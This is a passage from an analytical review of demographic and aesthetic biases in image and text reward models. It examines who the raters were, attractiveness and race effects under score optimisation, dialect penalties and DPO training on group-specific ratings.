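PickScore's raters used a web app that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues publicised on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit (*Pick-a-Pic*, 2023). Users typed a prompt, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie, and the app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. The training set has 583,747 comparisons by 4,375 users, an average of about 133 each. Users logged in with a Gmail or Discord account. The researchers published anonymised identifiers but no ages, genders or countries, so the data can be used to compare individual users but not demographic groups. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used the identifiers to model the individual tastes of the 631 most active users.

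Heavy users have less influence than the raw counts suggest. When training their model, Kirstain and colleagues gave each comparison less weight the more often its prompt appeared in the data. Someone who made 200 comparisons on one prompt therefore had about as much influence as someone who made a single comparison on another.

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected 136,892 comparisons from annotators hired through a data-labelling company. They report that 95.8% of the annotators had at least a college-level education, but do not give their nationality. The annotation instructions mention machine translations of the prompts into Chinese and warn that nudity may be inappropriate "in the Chinese cultural environment", so the annotators were probably Chinese. The researchers turned away applicants whose rankings agreed too little with their own and with those of other annotators.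 They also built the test set from the work of annotators who agreed with them more than average, so ImageReward's 65.1% accuracy on that test measures agreement with people who already shared the researchers' judgement.

The first version of HPS used about 25,000 choices from a Discord channel. For the second, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, hired 50 labellers and seven people to check their work. Thirty-two of the 57 were women, and only seven were in the oldest age band, 35 or above. The paper gives no nationality or ethnicity, although the pay of 20 yuan an hour suggests another Chinese pool. It calls them experts in a table but describes them in the text as average annotators with no training in art. Only one labeller ranked each set of four training images, so the 50 labellers ranked about 2,150 sets each. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may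 reflect the biases of these 57 people.

*HPSv3* (2025) describes a larger dataset of 1.17 million comparisons. Annotators had to match the choices of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, and the developers kept only pairs with strong agreement. They also took labels from Midjourney users on Discord. The agreement filter removes careless answers, but it also removes many of the pairs on which groups would differ. A pair can also pass the filter because the group that would have disagreed is missing from the pool.

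Each model predicts choices from its own pool well. The table shows the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly. Kirstain and colleagues reported the figures in the first column, and Wu and colleagues reported the rest.

| Model | PickScore's users | ImageReward's annotators | HPS v2's labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 70.5 | 62.9 | 79.8 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 |
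| HPS v2 | not tested | 65.7 | 83.3 |

This home advantage is weak evidence of inheritance, because the three pools also had different prompts, images and instructions, and ImageReward has a different base model. HPS v2 even slightly beat ImageReward on ImageReward's own test.

### Better-looking faces, better scores

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether people confuse the quality of an image with the looks of the person in it. They recruited 51 people through Prolific and kept the answers of 47. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces. The researchers told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated how attractive each face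 was, from 0 to 100.

The researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set, which should have been about equally realistic. Under both instructions, people tended to rank the photograph of the more attractive face higher. The tendency was weaker when the instruction asked about quality than when it mentioned aesthetic preference. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so they may have given higher ratings to faces they had already placed first.

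To see what this could do to a leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues fed the rankings into Elo, a rating system from chess that moves points from the loser of each match to the winner. From each set they took a less attractive real face and a more attractive generated one, with average attractiveness ratings of 34 and 68. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead on average, equivalent to winning about 67% of matches. When the researchers matched more attractive real faces with less attractive generated ones, the real faces led by only about 12 Elo points, but the attractiveness ratings in these matches differed by 10 points instead of 34. The researchers chose both kinds of match to show that a leaderboard could be vulnerable, so the 124-point gap doesn't measure the distortion in any existing leaderboard.

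They then tested preference models for the same leaning. They used editing software to strengthen or weaken 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 photographs, which gave 16,000 images. The table shows how closely each model's scores followed the strength of the "attractive" edit. MPS is another model trained on people's preferences.

| Model | Correlation with edited attractiveness | Strongest correlation among the other attributes |
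|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby (−0.58) |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young (0.56) |
| HPS v3 | 0.52 | Oval face (0.47) |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose (0.49) |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |

Attractiveness had the strongest correlation in every model except ImageReward. In ImageReward, the correlation disappeared when a language model wrote a specific caption for each face, while in the other models it persisted with every type of caption. Mannering and colleagues suggest that this may be because ImageReward's instructions to raters stressed accuracy and harmlessness more than personal taste. Their ranking experiment is consistent with this explanation, though ImageReward also differed in its raters and base model.

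The result was similar but weaker with real photographs. The researchers used them mainly to test HPS v3, the only one of the five models trained partly on real images. In each of two photo collections, its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with other people's attractiveness labels. Attractiveness would therefore account for about 12% of the variation in scores, a modest effect but one that is hard to attribute to editing.

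The comparison with models that supposedly lack human preferences is less convincing. Mannering and colleagues use unmodified CLIP and the LAION predictor as controls and describe both as "*not* trained on human preference data". This is true of CLIP, but the LAION predictor learned from people's ratings of more than 400,000 images, so it should count as a human-trained judge that did not show the pattern. Its strongest correlations were with blond hair, a pointy nose and earrings. CLIP is the better control, and its lack of a preference for attractive faces suggests that training on people's choices added one to PickScore and HPS v2.1. The LAION result suggests that training on human ratings doesn't always have this effect. It may matter whether people choose between two images or rate them one at a time, and how many of the images show faces.

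### A taste that most raters share

Suppose that people in every demographic group, shown two equally good portraits, pick the one with the more attractive face 65% of the time. A preference model trained on their choices would score that portrait higher by ln(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62. Because the groups agree, this gap would be the same for any mix of raters, so the sampling bias would be zero. The model would have learned its raters' preference, but that would not be evidence of a skewed sample.

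The face-ranking study found that people prefer attractive faces, and models trained on other people's choices show the same preference. PickScore was trained on the choices of thousands of anonymous web app users and HPS v2 on those of a few dozen contractors, yet PickScore and the updated HPS v2.1 favour attractive faces to a similar degree. A preference peculiar to one narrow group would be unlikely to appear in both models.

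The 65% figure is right if a developer wants to know which portrait people would rather look at, but wrong if the aim is to measure how well a generator draws faces. Recruiting more representative raters won't correct this, because raters share the preference. Changing the instructions might help, as the ranking experiment suggests. Mannering and colleagues also tried correcting the scores afterwards, by estimating each face's attractiveness and adjusting for it. For faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPS v3's scores from 0.33 to 0.09. But the estimates came from a model trained on earlier raters' opinions of beauty, so the correction depends on who those raters were.

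Even if all groups favor attractive faces equally, sampling bias can still affect which faces win when groups disagree about who is attractive. Suppose group A finds face X more attractive, group B finds face Y more attractive, and both pick the face they find more attractive 65% of the time. In the pool from the opening section, which is 80% A, X gets 59% of the votes. In the target population, which is 35% A, it would get 45.5%.

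It isn't clear how much of this happened in the real models. HPS v2.1's low scores for chubby faces and PickScore's high scores for young ones could reflect tastes that nearly everyone shares or just those of the models' raters. Mannering and colleagues recorded no personal data about their 47 participants, so they couldn't check whether groups differed. The test of inheritance from the opening section, with portraits as the items, could show which explanation is right.

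### Pushing the score higher

Scoring a finished image doesn't change it, but developers can also use a preference model to steer the generator. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, studied the results with a method called ReNO. A generator turns a block of random numbers, called noise, into an image that fits a prompt, and different noise gives a different image. ReNO leaves the generator alone and searches for noise that produces a higher-scoring image:

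1. Generate an image from the current noise and the prompt.
2. Score the image with the preference model.
3. Calculate how a small change to each number in the noise would affect the score.
4. Move all the numbers slightly in the direction that raises the score, then start again.

Written as a formula, each round is

new noise = old noise + η × gradient of [K(noise) + λ × score(image, prompt)]

Here the gradient is the direction of steepest increase, η sets the step size, λ sets how much the score counts, and K is a regularisation term that limits how far the noise moves from the kind the generator is designed to take. The researchers ran 100 rounds for each image with three generators.

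One experiment used prompts describing ordinary scenes, such as a woman holding a smartphone. After the researchers optimised the images with PickScore, a classifier flagged more of them as at least mildly sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work. The flagged share rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male ones. The area of exposed skin also increased more for women. PickScore had the largest effect of the scorers they tested.

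Optimisation can turn a small preference into a large effect by adding to it repeatedly. Suppose raters choose the slightly more revealing of two images 55% of the time, so the model scores that image 0.2 higher. After five such changes, the final image scores 1.0 higher than the original, and the model predicts that 73% of raters would choose it, even if no rater ever compared the two. If a developer keeps only the optimised image, every user sees it. The size of this amplification is unknown for Pick-a-Pic because Abdel Magid and colleagues didn't measure how often its users chose the more revealing image.

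The prompts may be as much a cause as the raters' taste. Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts, and Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that sexual content remained in the data despite their filters. Someone who asks for a sexual image and picks the more revealing one is judging correctly, but PickScore may have learned to apply that preference to prompts about smartphones too.

Mannering and colleagues ran the same method with HPS v2.1 and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". Despite the prompt, the average attractiveness of faces from the generator PixArt-α rose from 0.15 to 0.87 in 20 rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be partly because HPS v2's labellers were told to put an image's appeal and realism ahead of how well it matched the prompt. Optimisation made almost every face attractive, whereas the 47 people in the ranking study only leaned towards attractive faces.

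### When optimisation changes a person's race

Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested whether optimisation changes a person's apparent race when the prompt doesn't mention it. They searched for noise that would produce, say, a Black woman from a neutral prompt about a doctor, and then optimised the image using the same prompt. They classified each result by its similarity to portraits of people who had reported their own race. With ImageReward and HPS, the classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black subjects as White after optimisation. Across all non-White subjects, the figure was 76.1% for ImageReward, 89.2% for HPS and 36.2% for unmodified CLIP.

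The CLIP figure shows that much of this can happen without any human ratings. The generators are another likely cause. In the study by Mannering and colleagues, PixArt-α produced 300 faces from prompts that did not mention race, and a classifier labelled all of them White, even before optimisation. Noise that yields a Black doctor from a neutral prompt is therefore unusual, and disturbing it might be enough to make the generator produce a White face, as it usually does. But when Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised for lower scores instead, non-White subjects mostly kept their apparent race. If any disturbance were enough to make a face White, these subjects should have turned White too, so the scores must be partly responsible.

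The researchers compared the scores of similar images that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward gave White subjects the highest average rank and Asian subjects the lowest, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". If the raters for both models were mostly Chinese, as the documents suggest, they did not pass on a simple preference for people like themselves, and a rater pool's nationality is not enough to predict which group a judge will favor. The raters may still have preferred White faces in the images they rated, perhaps because the prompts were full of references to Western art or because the generators drew White faces better. The base models could also be responsible.

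The effects on gender also vary in direction. ImageReward turned more than 39% of the female subjects into apparently male ones when the prompts described occupations. With HPS v2.1 and prompts for a face, Mannering and colleagues found that 61 faces changed from male to female and three from female to male.

### A penalty for edited pixels

Auditors can also mistake the effect of their own edits for a bias. Xu, who was not involved in ImageReward, tested this by changing only the lightness of a person's skin in an image, by up to 15 units in either direction on a standard scale from 0 to 100. Xu edited 54 faces from an image generator and 210 real photographs this way, and compared each edited image's score with the original's.

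The table shows the difference between the effects of lightening and darkening. A negative figure means that the darker version did better.

| Scorer | Generated faces | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | −0.211 | +0.032 |
| PickScore | −0.051 (could be zero) | −0.008 (could be zero) |
| HPS v2 | −0.0027 | +0.0022 |
| ImageReward | +0.014 (could be zero) | +0.016 (could be zero) |

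The LAION predictor appeared to give clearly higher scores to darker skin on generated faces. On real photographs, it gave higher scores to lighter skin, but the effect was less than a sixth as large. When the predictor was used to pick the highest-scoring of four versions, its picks among generated faces were darker by about one level on a six-level scale of skin types, while its picks among real photographs showed no detectable shift. An audit that used only generated faces would have reported a large bias that doesn't apply to photographs.

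Xu attributes the result to differences in how the generator draws people with lighter and darker skin. This can't be the whole explanation, because each comparison used two versions of the same image. The generated faces may have been too brightly lit, so that darkening the skin improved the picture, but Xu did not test this.

For the LAION predictor and PickScore, the main effect on real photographs was that the original image scored highest. Making the skin either darker or lighter lowered the score. Someone who tested only darker skin would have seen scores fall and might have concluded that the models were biased against dark skin. Xu also changed the lightness of everything except the skin, and this lowered the two models' scores about as much, so the penalty was evidently for altering any part of the photograph.

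Xu's attempt to study body shape failed because of the same problem. When Xu stretched or squeezed people's torsos, scores fell as the distortion increased but barely correlated with how wide the person looked. Xu therefore makes no claim about whether the models favour thin people.

Xu describes HPS v2 as practically insensitive to skin lightness because its scores changed very little compared with the LAION predictor's. That comparison seems unfair because the two models use different scales. In the images that Mannering and colleagues generated, HPS v2.1 scores typically varied by only 0.01 to 0.02, so a shift of 0.002 is small but not negligible. When Xu used HPS v2 to pick the best of four versions, the choices shifted noticeably towards darker skin for generated faces and slightly towards lighter skin for real ones.

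A penalty for editing is unlikely to explain the results for attractiveness. Mannering and colleagues edited faces to look both more and less attractive, and a penalty that lowered scores equally for both would produce almost no correlation between attractiveness and score. The unedited photographs matter because the editing software may also have changed other features, such as age or make-up.

Xu's results neither confirm nor refute the racial rankings that Abdel Magid and colleagues found, because race involves much more than skin lightness. Those rankings may not hold for real photographs, because they came from sets of synthetic images that sometimes differed in details such as earrings or background as well as race. The use of synthetic images matters less for the optimisation results, because developers use these models to optimise generated images.

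## Text reward models: whose opinions and whose dialect they favour

Developers of image preference models adapted a method first used on text. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors from the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. OpenAI then trained a reward model on their rankings.

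### InstructGPT's labellers

OpenAI chose its labellers partly for how often they agreed with its researchers. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI set a soft cut-off at 75% agreement with the researchers' choices. It also wanted a team that could recognise text offensive to many different groups. Because it could not legally hire by demographic traits, it asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging.

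Only 19 labellers, about half the team, answered a voluntary demographic survey. Three-quarters of them were under 35, men and women were fairly evenly represented, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. The labellers who didn't answer may have been different. OpenAI's pools also varied between projects. In a similar survey for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the 21 labellers who responded were more likely to be White and American.

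OpenAI tested whether the reward model had merely learned its own labellers' habits by dividing the labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Geva and colleagues had recommended separating training and test raters in this way. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the held-out labellers, so most of what they learned carried over to new people.

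But the new people came from the same pool. All five groups had passed the same screening, followed the same instructions and could ask the researchers questions in the same chat room. Like the random splits of users' feedback on coding tools, this test could not detect a preference that all five groups shared.

OpenAI also hired a second team of labellers from the same suppliers, without the screening. They too strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3. This is a somewhat better test because it removes the selection for agreement with the researchers, but the comparison was easy. In the main evaluation, labellers chose the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 85% of the time. If people unlike the labellers made up half of the target population, they would have to choose InstructGPT less than 15% of the time for GPT-3 to win overall. That seems very unlikely,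 so OpenAI's claim that InstructGPT was better holds.

The reward model is less reliable on finer judgments. The original labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. By the same rough calculation as for the AI-written research reports, a judge that always sided with the majority would match about 84% of their choices. The reward models fell well short of that, and OpenAI did not report whether they made more errors for some groups of labellers than for others.

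### Turning scores into opinions

Elle tested seven open reward models on questions with no correct answer to find out whose opinions they matched. Most of the analysis used OpinionQA, which contains 493 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. It records the answers of 60 groups defined by 12 traits, such as age, income and religion.

Elle gave each reward model a question with one possible answer at a time, recorded the scores, and converted them into shares with a function called a softmax:

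share of an answer = e^(its score) / Σ e^(score of each possible answer)

With two possible answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Elle then compared the shares with the percentages of a group's members who gave each answer:

alignment = average over questions of (1 − distance / greatest possible distance)

When answers have a natural order, the distance is the share of the total that must move multiplied by the number of steps it moves. Suppose a model's shares for "good", "neutral" and "bad" are 50%, 30% and 20%, while a group's are 30%, 30% and 40%. To match the group, 20% of the model's total must move two steps, from "good" to "bad", so the distance is 0.4. The greatest possible distance is 2, so the alignment on that question is 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8.

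The second source was PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, including samples representative of the British and American populations. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Elle puts the number at 27,172, but this is probably a count of individual exchanges. Unlike most feedback data, PRISM records participants' traits, including age, gender, education, religion and region. Elle used a different distance measure here because the answers had no natural order.

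On PRISM, alignment with the participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 for the reward model Beaver to 0.930 for the larger of two Pythia-based models. Alignment varied much more between reward models than between demographic groups.

These absolute figures may be a poor measure of opinions, because they depend on how widely a model's scores are spread. Suppose 60% of a group choose the first of two answers. A model that scores that answer 0.405 higher than the other gives it a 60% share, so its alignment is a perfect 1. If a second model's scores are ten times as far apart, it gives the first answer a 98% share and its alignment is only 0.62. Both models rank the same answer first, and a developer could compensate for the difference in scale by changing β in RLHF.

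### The ranking of groups

Elle therefore puts more weight on how each model ranked the groups, from best aligned to worst. The models' rankings were fairly similar, with a mean rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). Elle reports that alignment was best with people from the American South with less formal education. This probably combines separate findings about region and education, since OpinionQA mostly defines groups by one trait at a time.

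The models agreed much more about some traits than others.

| Trait | Mean rank correlation between models |
|---|---|
| Income | 0.91 |
| Political party | 0.83 |
| Age | 0.80 |
| Political ideology | 0.69 |
| Religion | 0.67 |
| Region | 0.45 |
| Gender | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.42 |
| Ethnicity | 0.30 |
| US citizenship | 0.05 |

Region and education, the two traits in the headline finding, are in the lower half. These figures are hard to interpret when a trait has few groups. With only two groups, men and women, the mean correlation is 0.43 when six of the seven models put the same one first. If each model picked at random, a split at least that one-sided would occur one time in eight. For the four regions, agreement as strong as 0.45 would occur only about 1% of the time if the seven models ranked them independently and at random.

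However, the seven reward models were not independent, since three came from one project, OpenAssistant, and probably learned from many of the same raters. The agreement was also weaker on PRISM, where the correlation for one trait was 0.08.

### Why the models might agree

If the raters caused the common ranking, those for most of the seven models must have had something in common. Elle doesn't report what data trained each model. Starling and UltraRM learned at least partly from a language model's ratings, so their leanings can't come only from human raters. The best-documented groups of human raters from the period also don't resemble Southerners with little formal education. Most of the contractors for *WebGPT* had degrees, and many of InstructGPT's labellers lived in Southeast Asia. A reward model that simply copied people like these would probably match the opinions of graduates.

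The base models are another possible explanation. The seven reward models used at least two different kinds, DeBERTa and Pythia, but developers train most base models on similar web text, which could give them similar leanings. Elle's stereotype tests offer some evidence against this explanation, because the seven models' results varied more than they should have if shared text had given them all the same social leanings. When a question could not be answered from the information given, the smaller Pythia model tended to favour the answer "unknown", while Beaver never did. UltraRM tended to favour stereotyped statements over their opposites, and the OpenAssistant models mostly did not. But some of the models also gave high scores to absurd answers, so part of the variation may just reflect weak models.

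The softmax could also produce a common ranking by itself. If a reward model scored every answer the same, the softmax would give each answer to a two-answer question a 50% share. A group that splits 55 to 45 would then have an alignment of 0.95, and a group that splits 80 to 20 would have an alignment of 0.70. Any model with small differences between its scores will tend to align more closely with groups whose members disagree, whatever they disagree about.

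This fits part of Elle's results surprisingly well. People with more extreme political ideologies, who presumably give one-sided answers to many political questions, were among the worst aligned, while people who gave their party as "Other", presumably a mixed group, were among the best. The survey data could show whether Southerners and people with less education also give more evenly divided answers. Elle could test this explanation by repeating the analysis with an imaginary model that scores every answer equally. If the same groups were still the best aligned, the finding would not be evidence about the raters or the base models.

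Elle also tried demographic prompting, for example by telling the reward models to answer as a woman would. This had very small effects, and most models matched a group's opinions better without it. Naming another group in the prompt is probably not enough to correct a reward model that favours some groups.

### African American Language

Dialect bias can be tested more directly, because researchers can rewrite a text in another dialect while trying to keep its meaning. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared how 17 reward models scored texts in African American Language (AAL) and White Mainstream English (WME). AAL is a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada, and WME is the paper's name for what is often called standard American English.

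The study used 1,843 items from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, after removing the programming questions. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. A program applied ten rules of African American Language (AAL) grammar, such as dropping "is", and then ten rules that change spelling to match pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" In earlier tests, AAL speakers had judged that each grammar rule worked correctly at least 91.4% of the time. AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the spelling changes 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness.

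All 17 models picked the better answer less often when the text was in AAL. Their accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, from about 78% to 74%, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Since guessing would score 50%, the models lost about a seventh of their advantage over chance. In the PIN example, one model scored a refusal above an answer that revealed the number when the text was in WME, but did the reverse when it was in AAL.

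Mire and colleagues then compared scores for the same answer in the two dialects. On the translated items, all 17 models scored the WME version higher, by a large margin of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets, six models scored WME higher, nine scored AAL higher and two showed no significant difference.

The difference between the two tests resembles the penalty for edited pixels that Xu found in image models. In the first test, a program had altered the AAL version. In the second, most of the AAL texts were original tweets that people had rewritten in WME. The altered text may therefore have been at a disadvantage in both tests. The program also produced some odd spellings, such as "uploat" for "upload", which a reward model might penalise as mistakes. The tests also differed because the tweets had no prompts and did not resemble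 a chatbot's answers. Adding a similar number of meaningless spelling changes to the WME texts would help show how much of the penalty is specific to AAL.

The models also scored WME answers higher than AAL ones even when the prompt was in AAL. Averaged over the 17 models, the preference for WME was 0.62 standard deviations for WME prompts and 0.57 for AAL prompts. Training a chatbot with a reward model like these would push it to reply in WME to everyone.

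A preference for answers in White Mainstream English (WME) might match what many speakers of African American Language (AAL) want from a chatbot. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, since nobody benefits when a reward model fails to recognise the better answer.

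Mire and colleagues suggest that the loss came partly from a shortage of AAL in the training data, and they confirmed the shortage with a program that detects dialects. That would be a problem with the items being rated, not necessarily with the raters. If developers had hired only AAL speakers but shown them only WME answers, the reward models would still have had little chance to learn what a good answer looks like in AAL. Raters who looked down on AAL could also have taught the models to penalise it.

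### The same answer for a different user

A reward model might also score the same answer differently depending on who asked the question. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tested this on a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. They wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except for the person's race (White or Black) or gender (male or female). They kept only pairs where this difference should not matter, such as requests for cooking instructions. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the researchers scored each answer under both prompts. To keep the answers identical, they used only those that did not mention the person's race or gender.

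| | White v. Black prompt | Male v. female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in score | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Comparisons in which the White or male prompt got the higher score | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Difference for answers written for the White or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Difference for answers written for the Black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

Most of the effect of these average differences, which look like favouritism towards White people and men, disappears in training. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If every answer to one prompt scores 0.24 higher, the gaps don't change, and nothing in the reward model's training prevents such a shift. The shift also has no effect on a chatbot if its training compares answers only within each prompt, as Demir and colleagues' method did. It would matter if a developer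 compared scores across prompts. For example, if the developer kept every conversation that scored above some threshold, more conversations with White and male users would pass.

The difference between the last two rows has more serious consequences. Answers got an extra reward of about 0.089 for race and 0.146 for gender when the prompt matched the one they were written for. If two answers are otherwise equal, one written for a White user and one for a Black user, the reward model predicts that the matching answer will win 52% of the time. The equivalent figure for gender is 54%. Optimisation can amplify these small advantages. If the two answers start out equally likely, then under the RLHF formula in the opening section with β = 10, the matching answer's share rises from 50% to 71% for race and 81% for gender.

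Demir and colleagues found amplification in practice. They trained a small language model on prompts that did not mention people, then trained it further against the Skywork reward model. It became more helpful, but its answers to the two versions of a prompt grew further apart in content and tone. The researchers reduced the problem by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt and penalising any gap, but the gap still grew during training.

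The test covers one reward model and doesn't show where the extra reward comes from. The people who compared answers for the training data may have preferred those tailored to the user, or the base model may already have linked certain content with certain groups.

### Leanings from before the ratings

Christian and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of where reward models' biases come from. Their experiment, described in the opening section, linked Llama-based reward models with words about achievement and Gemma-based ones with words about relationships.

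They found the same difference in ten leading reward models that other developers had released. When the prompt was to name the greatest thing ever, the ten words that the Gemma-based models scored highest included an average of five about relationships and none about achievement. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 relationship words and 2.33 achievement words, so they also favoured relationships, but by less.

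To find where the difference came from, Christian and colleagues looked at how likely Llama and Gemma themselves were to produce each word. They found the difference both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the earlier, pretrained versions. The pretrained versions are better evidence of its origin, because the instruction-following ones had further training that may have included human ratings.

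The researchers also reversed the usual logic of RLHF. The formula in the opening section uses an answer's score to turn its old probability into a new one. Anyone who knows both probabilities can solve it for the score:

score = (1/β) × ln(new probability / old probability) + constant

The log ratio of a word's probabilities in two models gives the reward that would have turned one model into the other, even if nobody trained it that way. The raw ratio exaggerates changes in very rare words, so the researchers multiplied it by the word's average probability in the two models. A word that goes from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9, but its weighted score is almost zero. In all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models they scored, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

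Preference training did move the two models' scores closer together, which suggests that the ratings influenced both in the same direction. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and lowered them for "accuracy". Switching to a different preference dataset made little difference to the remaining gap, although neither dataset separated raters by group. Christian and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues (2026), who found that differences between base models narrowed during training but did not disappear.

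More ratings may not always remove the leanings a reward model inherits from its base model. Another team trained Llama and Gemma versions of a reward model on more than 630,000 preferences, and a large gap remained between the two. The team used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too.

These experiments did not vary the raters, so they don't rule out that reward models also inherit leanings from raters. They also tested single-word answers to a question few raters would have seen, where a base model's leanings are most likely to persist. The ratings probably matter more on everyday requests, for which raters compare answers thousands of times. Ali and colleagues found differences when they changed the social group that supplied the ratings, though not in reward models.

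Researchers could measure the influence of both the raters and the base model by running the opening section's test of inheritance on each of two base models, which would produce four reward models. If the scores differed more between the rater groups than between the base models, the raters would be the stronger influence on those items. Which influence is stronger would probably depend on the number of ratings. Meta's judge of code comments learned from feedback on about 1,500 code changes, far fewer than the roughly 100,000 preferences that brought the Llama and Gemma versions close together. The judge probably kept most of Llama's leanings on anything the feedback did not cover, whichever developers supplied the ratings.

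## Training models on ratings from one social group at a time

Ali and colleagues trained separate copies of the same base models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black people, then compared the results. This comes close to directly testing whether automated judges inherit the preferences of the people whose ratings they are trained on, except that these models write answers instead of judging them.

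### The raters and the responses

The 1,095 participants came from Prolific, with 563 in the United States and 525 in Germany. Women and men took part in nearly equal numbers. The sample included 748 White and 138 Black participants, and 587 people who leaned liberal and 208 who leaned conservative.

The researchers used 1,761 prompt-response pairs on gender-related topics. The responses came from a language model without safety filtering. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as a certain kind of person, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. Each participant rated the responses in five pairs for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings in total.

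About three people rated each response, and they disagreed on roughly 85% of the pairs. That figure includes any difference, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree".

### What "18% less toxic" means

Ali and colleagues report that men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. The figure refers to odds, and the difference in ratings is smaller than it suggests. It comes from an ordinal regression, a method for answers that have an order but no fixed distance between them. The researchers first merged the five options into "disagree", "neutral" and "agree". They then fitted

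ln(odds of a rating above a given cut-off) = constant for that cut-off + effects of the rater's traits + adjustments for the individual rater and the context

The method assumes that a trait has the same effect at both cut-offs, between "disagree" and "neutral" and between "neutral" and "agree". The effect of being a man was −0.197, and e^−0.197 is 0.821, so men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were about 18% lower than women's. If a woman has a 50% chance of agreeing that a response is toxic, an otherwise similar man has a 45% chance. The last column below gives the same conversion for other groups.

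| Comparison | Quality | Odds ratio | Chance of "agree" if the comparison group's is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men v. women | Toxicity | 0.821 | 45% |
| Conservatives v. liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.271 | 56% |
| Black v. White | Emotional awareness | 1.436 | 59% |
| Aged 51–60 v. 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.594 | 37% |

The conservatives' difference in emotional awareness was 27.1%. The paper's abstract gives 27.9%, which is the figure for sensitivity. Age had a clear effect only on helpfulness, although in HUMAINE, age shifted the chatbot rankings more than ethnicity or politics did.

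The regressions tested 70 group effects, and seven were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce three or four. Some of the seven are too strong to dismiss as chance, but the differences in toxicity and emotional awareness, which the training experiments build on, are not the strongest.

### From ratings to a trained model

Most of the experiments used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler alternative to RLHF. It trains a chatbot on people's choices without building a separate reward model. It relies on the formula that Christian and colleagues used to work out a score from two probabilities:

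implicit reward = (1/β) × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out when two answers are compared. Here β has the same meaning as in the opening section, although Rafailov and colleagues use the symbol for the inverse. DPO adjusts the chatbot to minimise

loss = −average of ln σ(implicit reward of preferred answer − implicit reward of rejected answer)

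where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The votes that would have set a reward model's scores now set the chatbot's own probabilities. If a chatbot starts with even chances of writing X or Y and β is 1, ideal training on the choices of group A from the opening section would make it write X 70% of the time. Training on group B's choices would make it write X 30% of the time.

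Participants rated responses one at a time, so Ali and colleagues had to turn the ratings into pairs, treating the better-rated response as preferred and the worse-rated one as rejected. The paper doesn't report how many pairs each group's ratings produced. Since each person saw only five responses, many pairs probably combined ratings from different people. In those pairs, a gap between one person's 4 and another's 2 may reflect how the two people use the scale. *PEBS* (2026) addresses this problem in another dataset by fitting a separate calibration for each rater.

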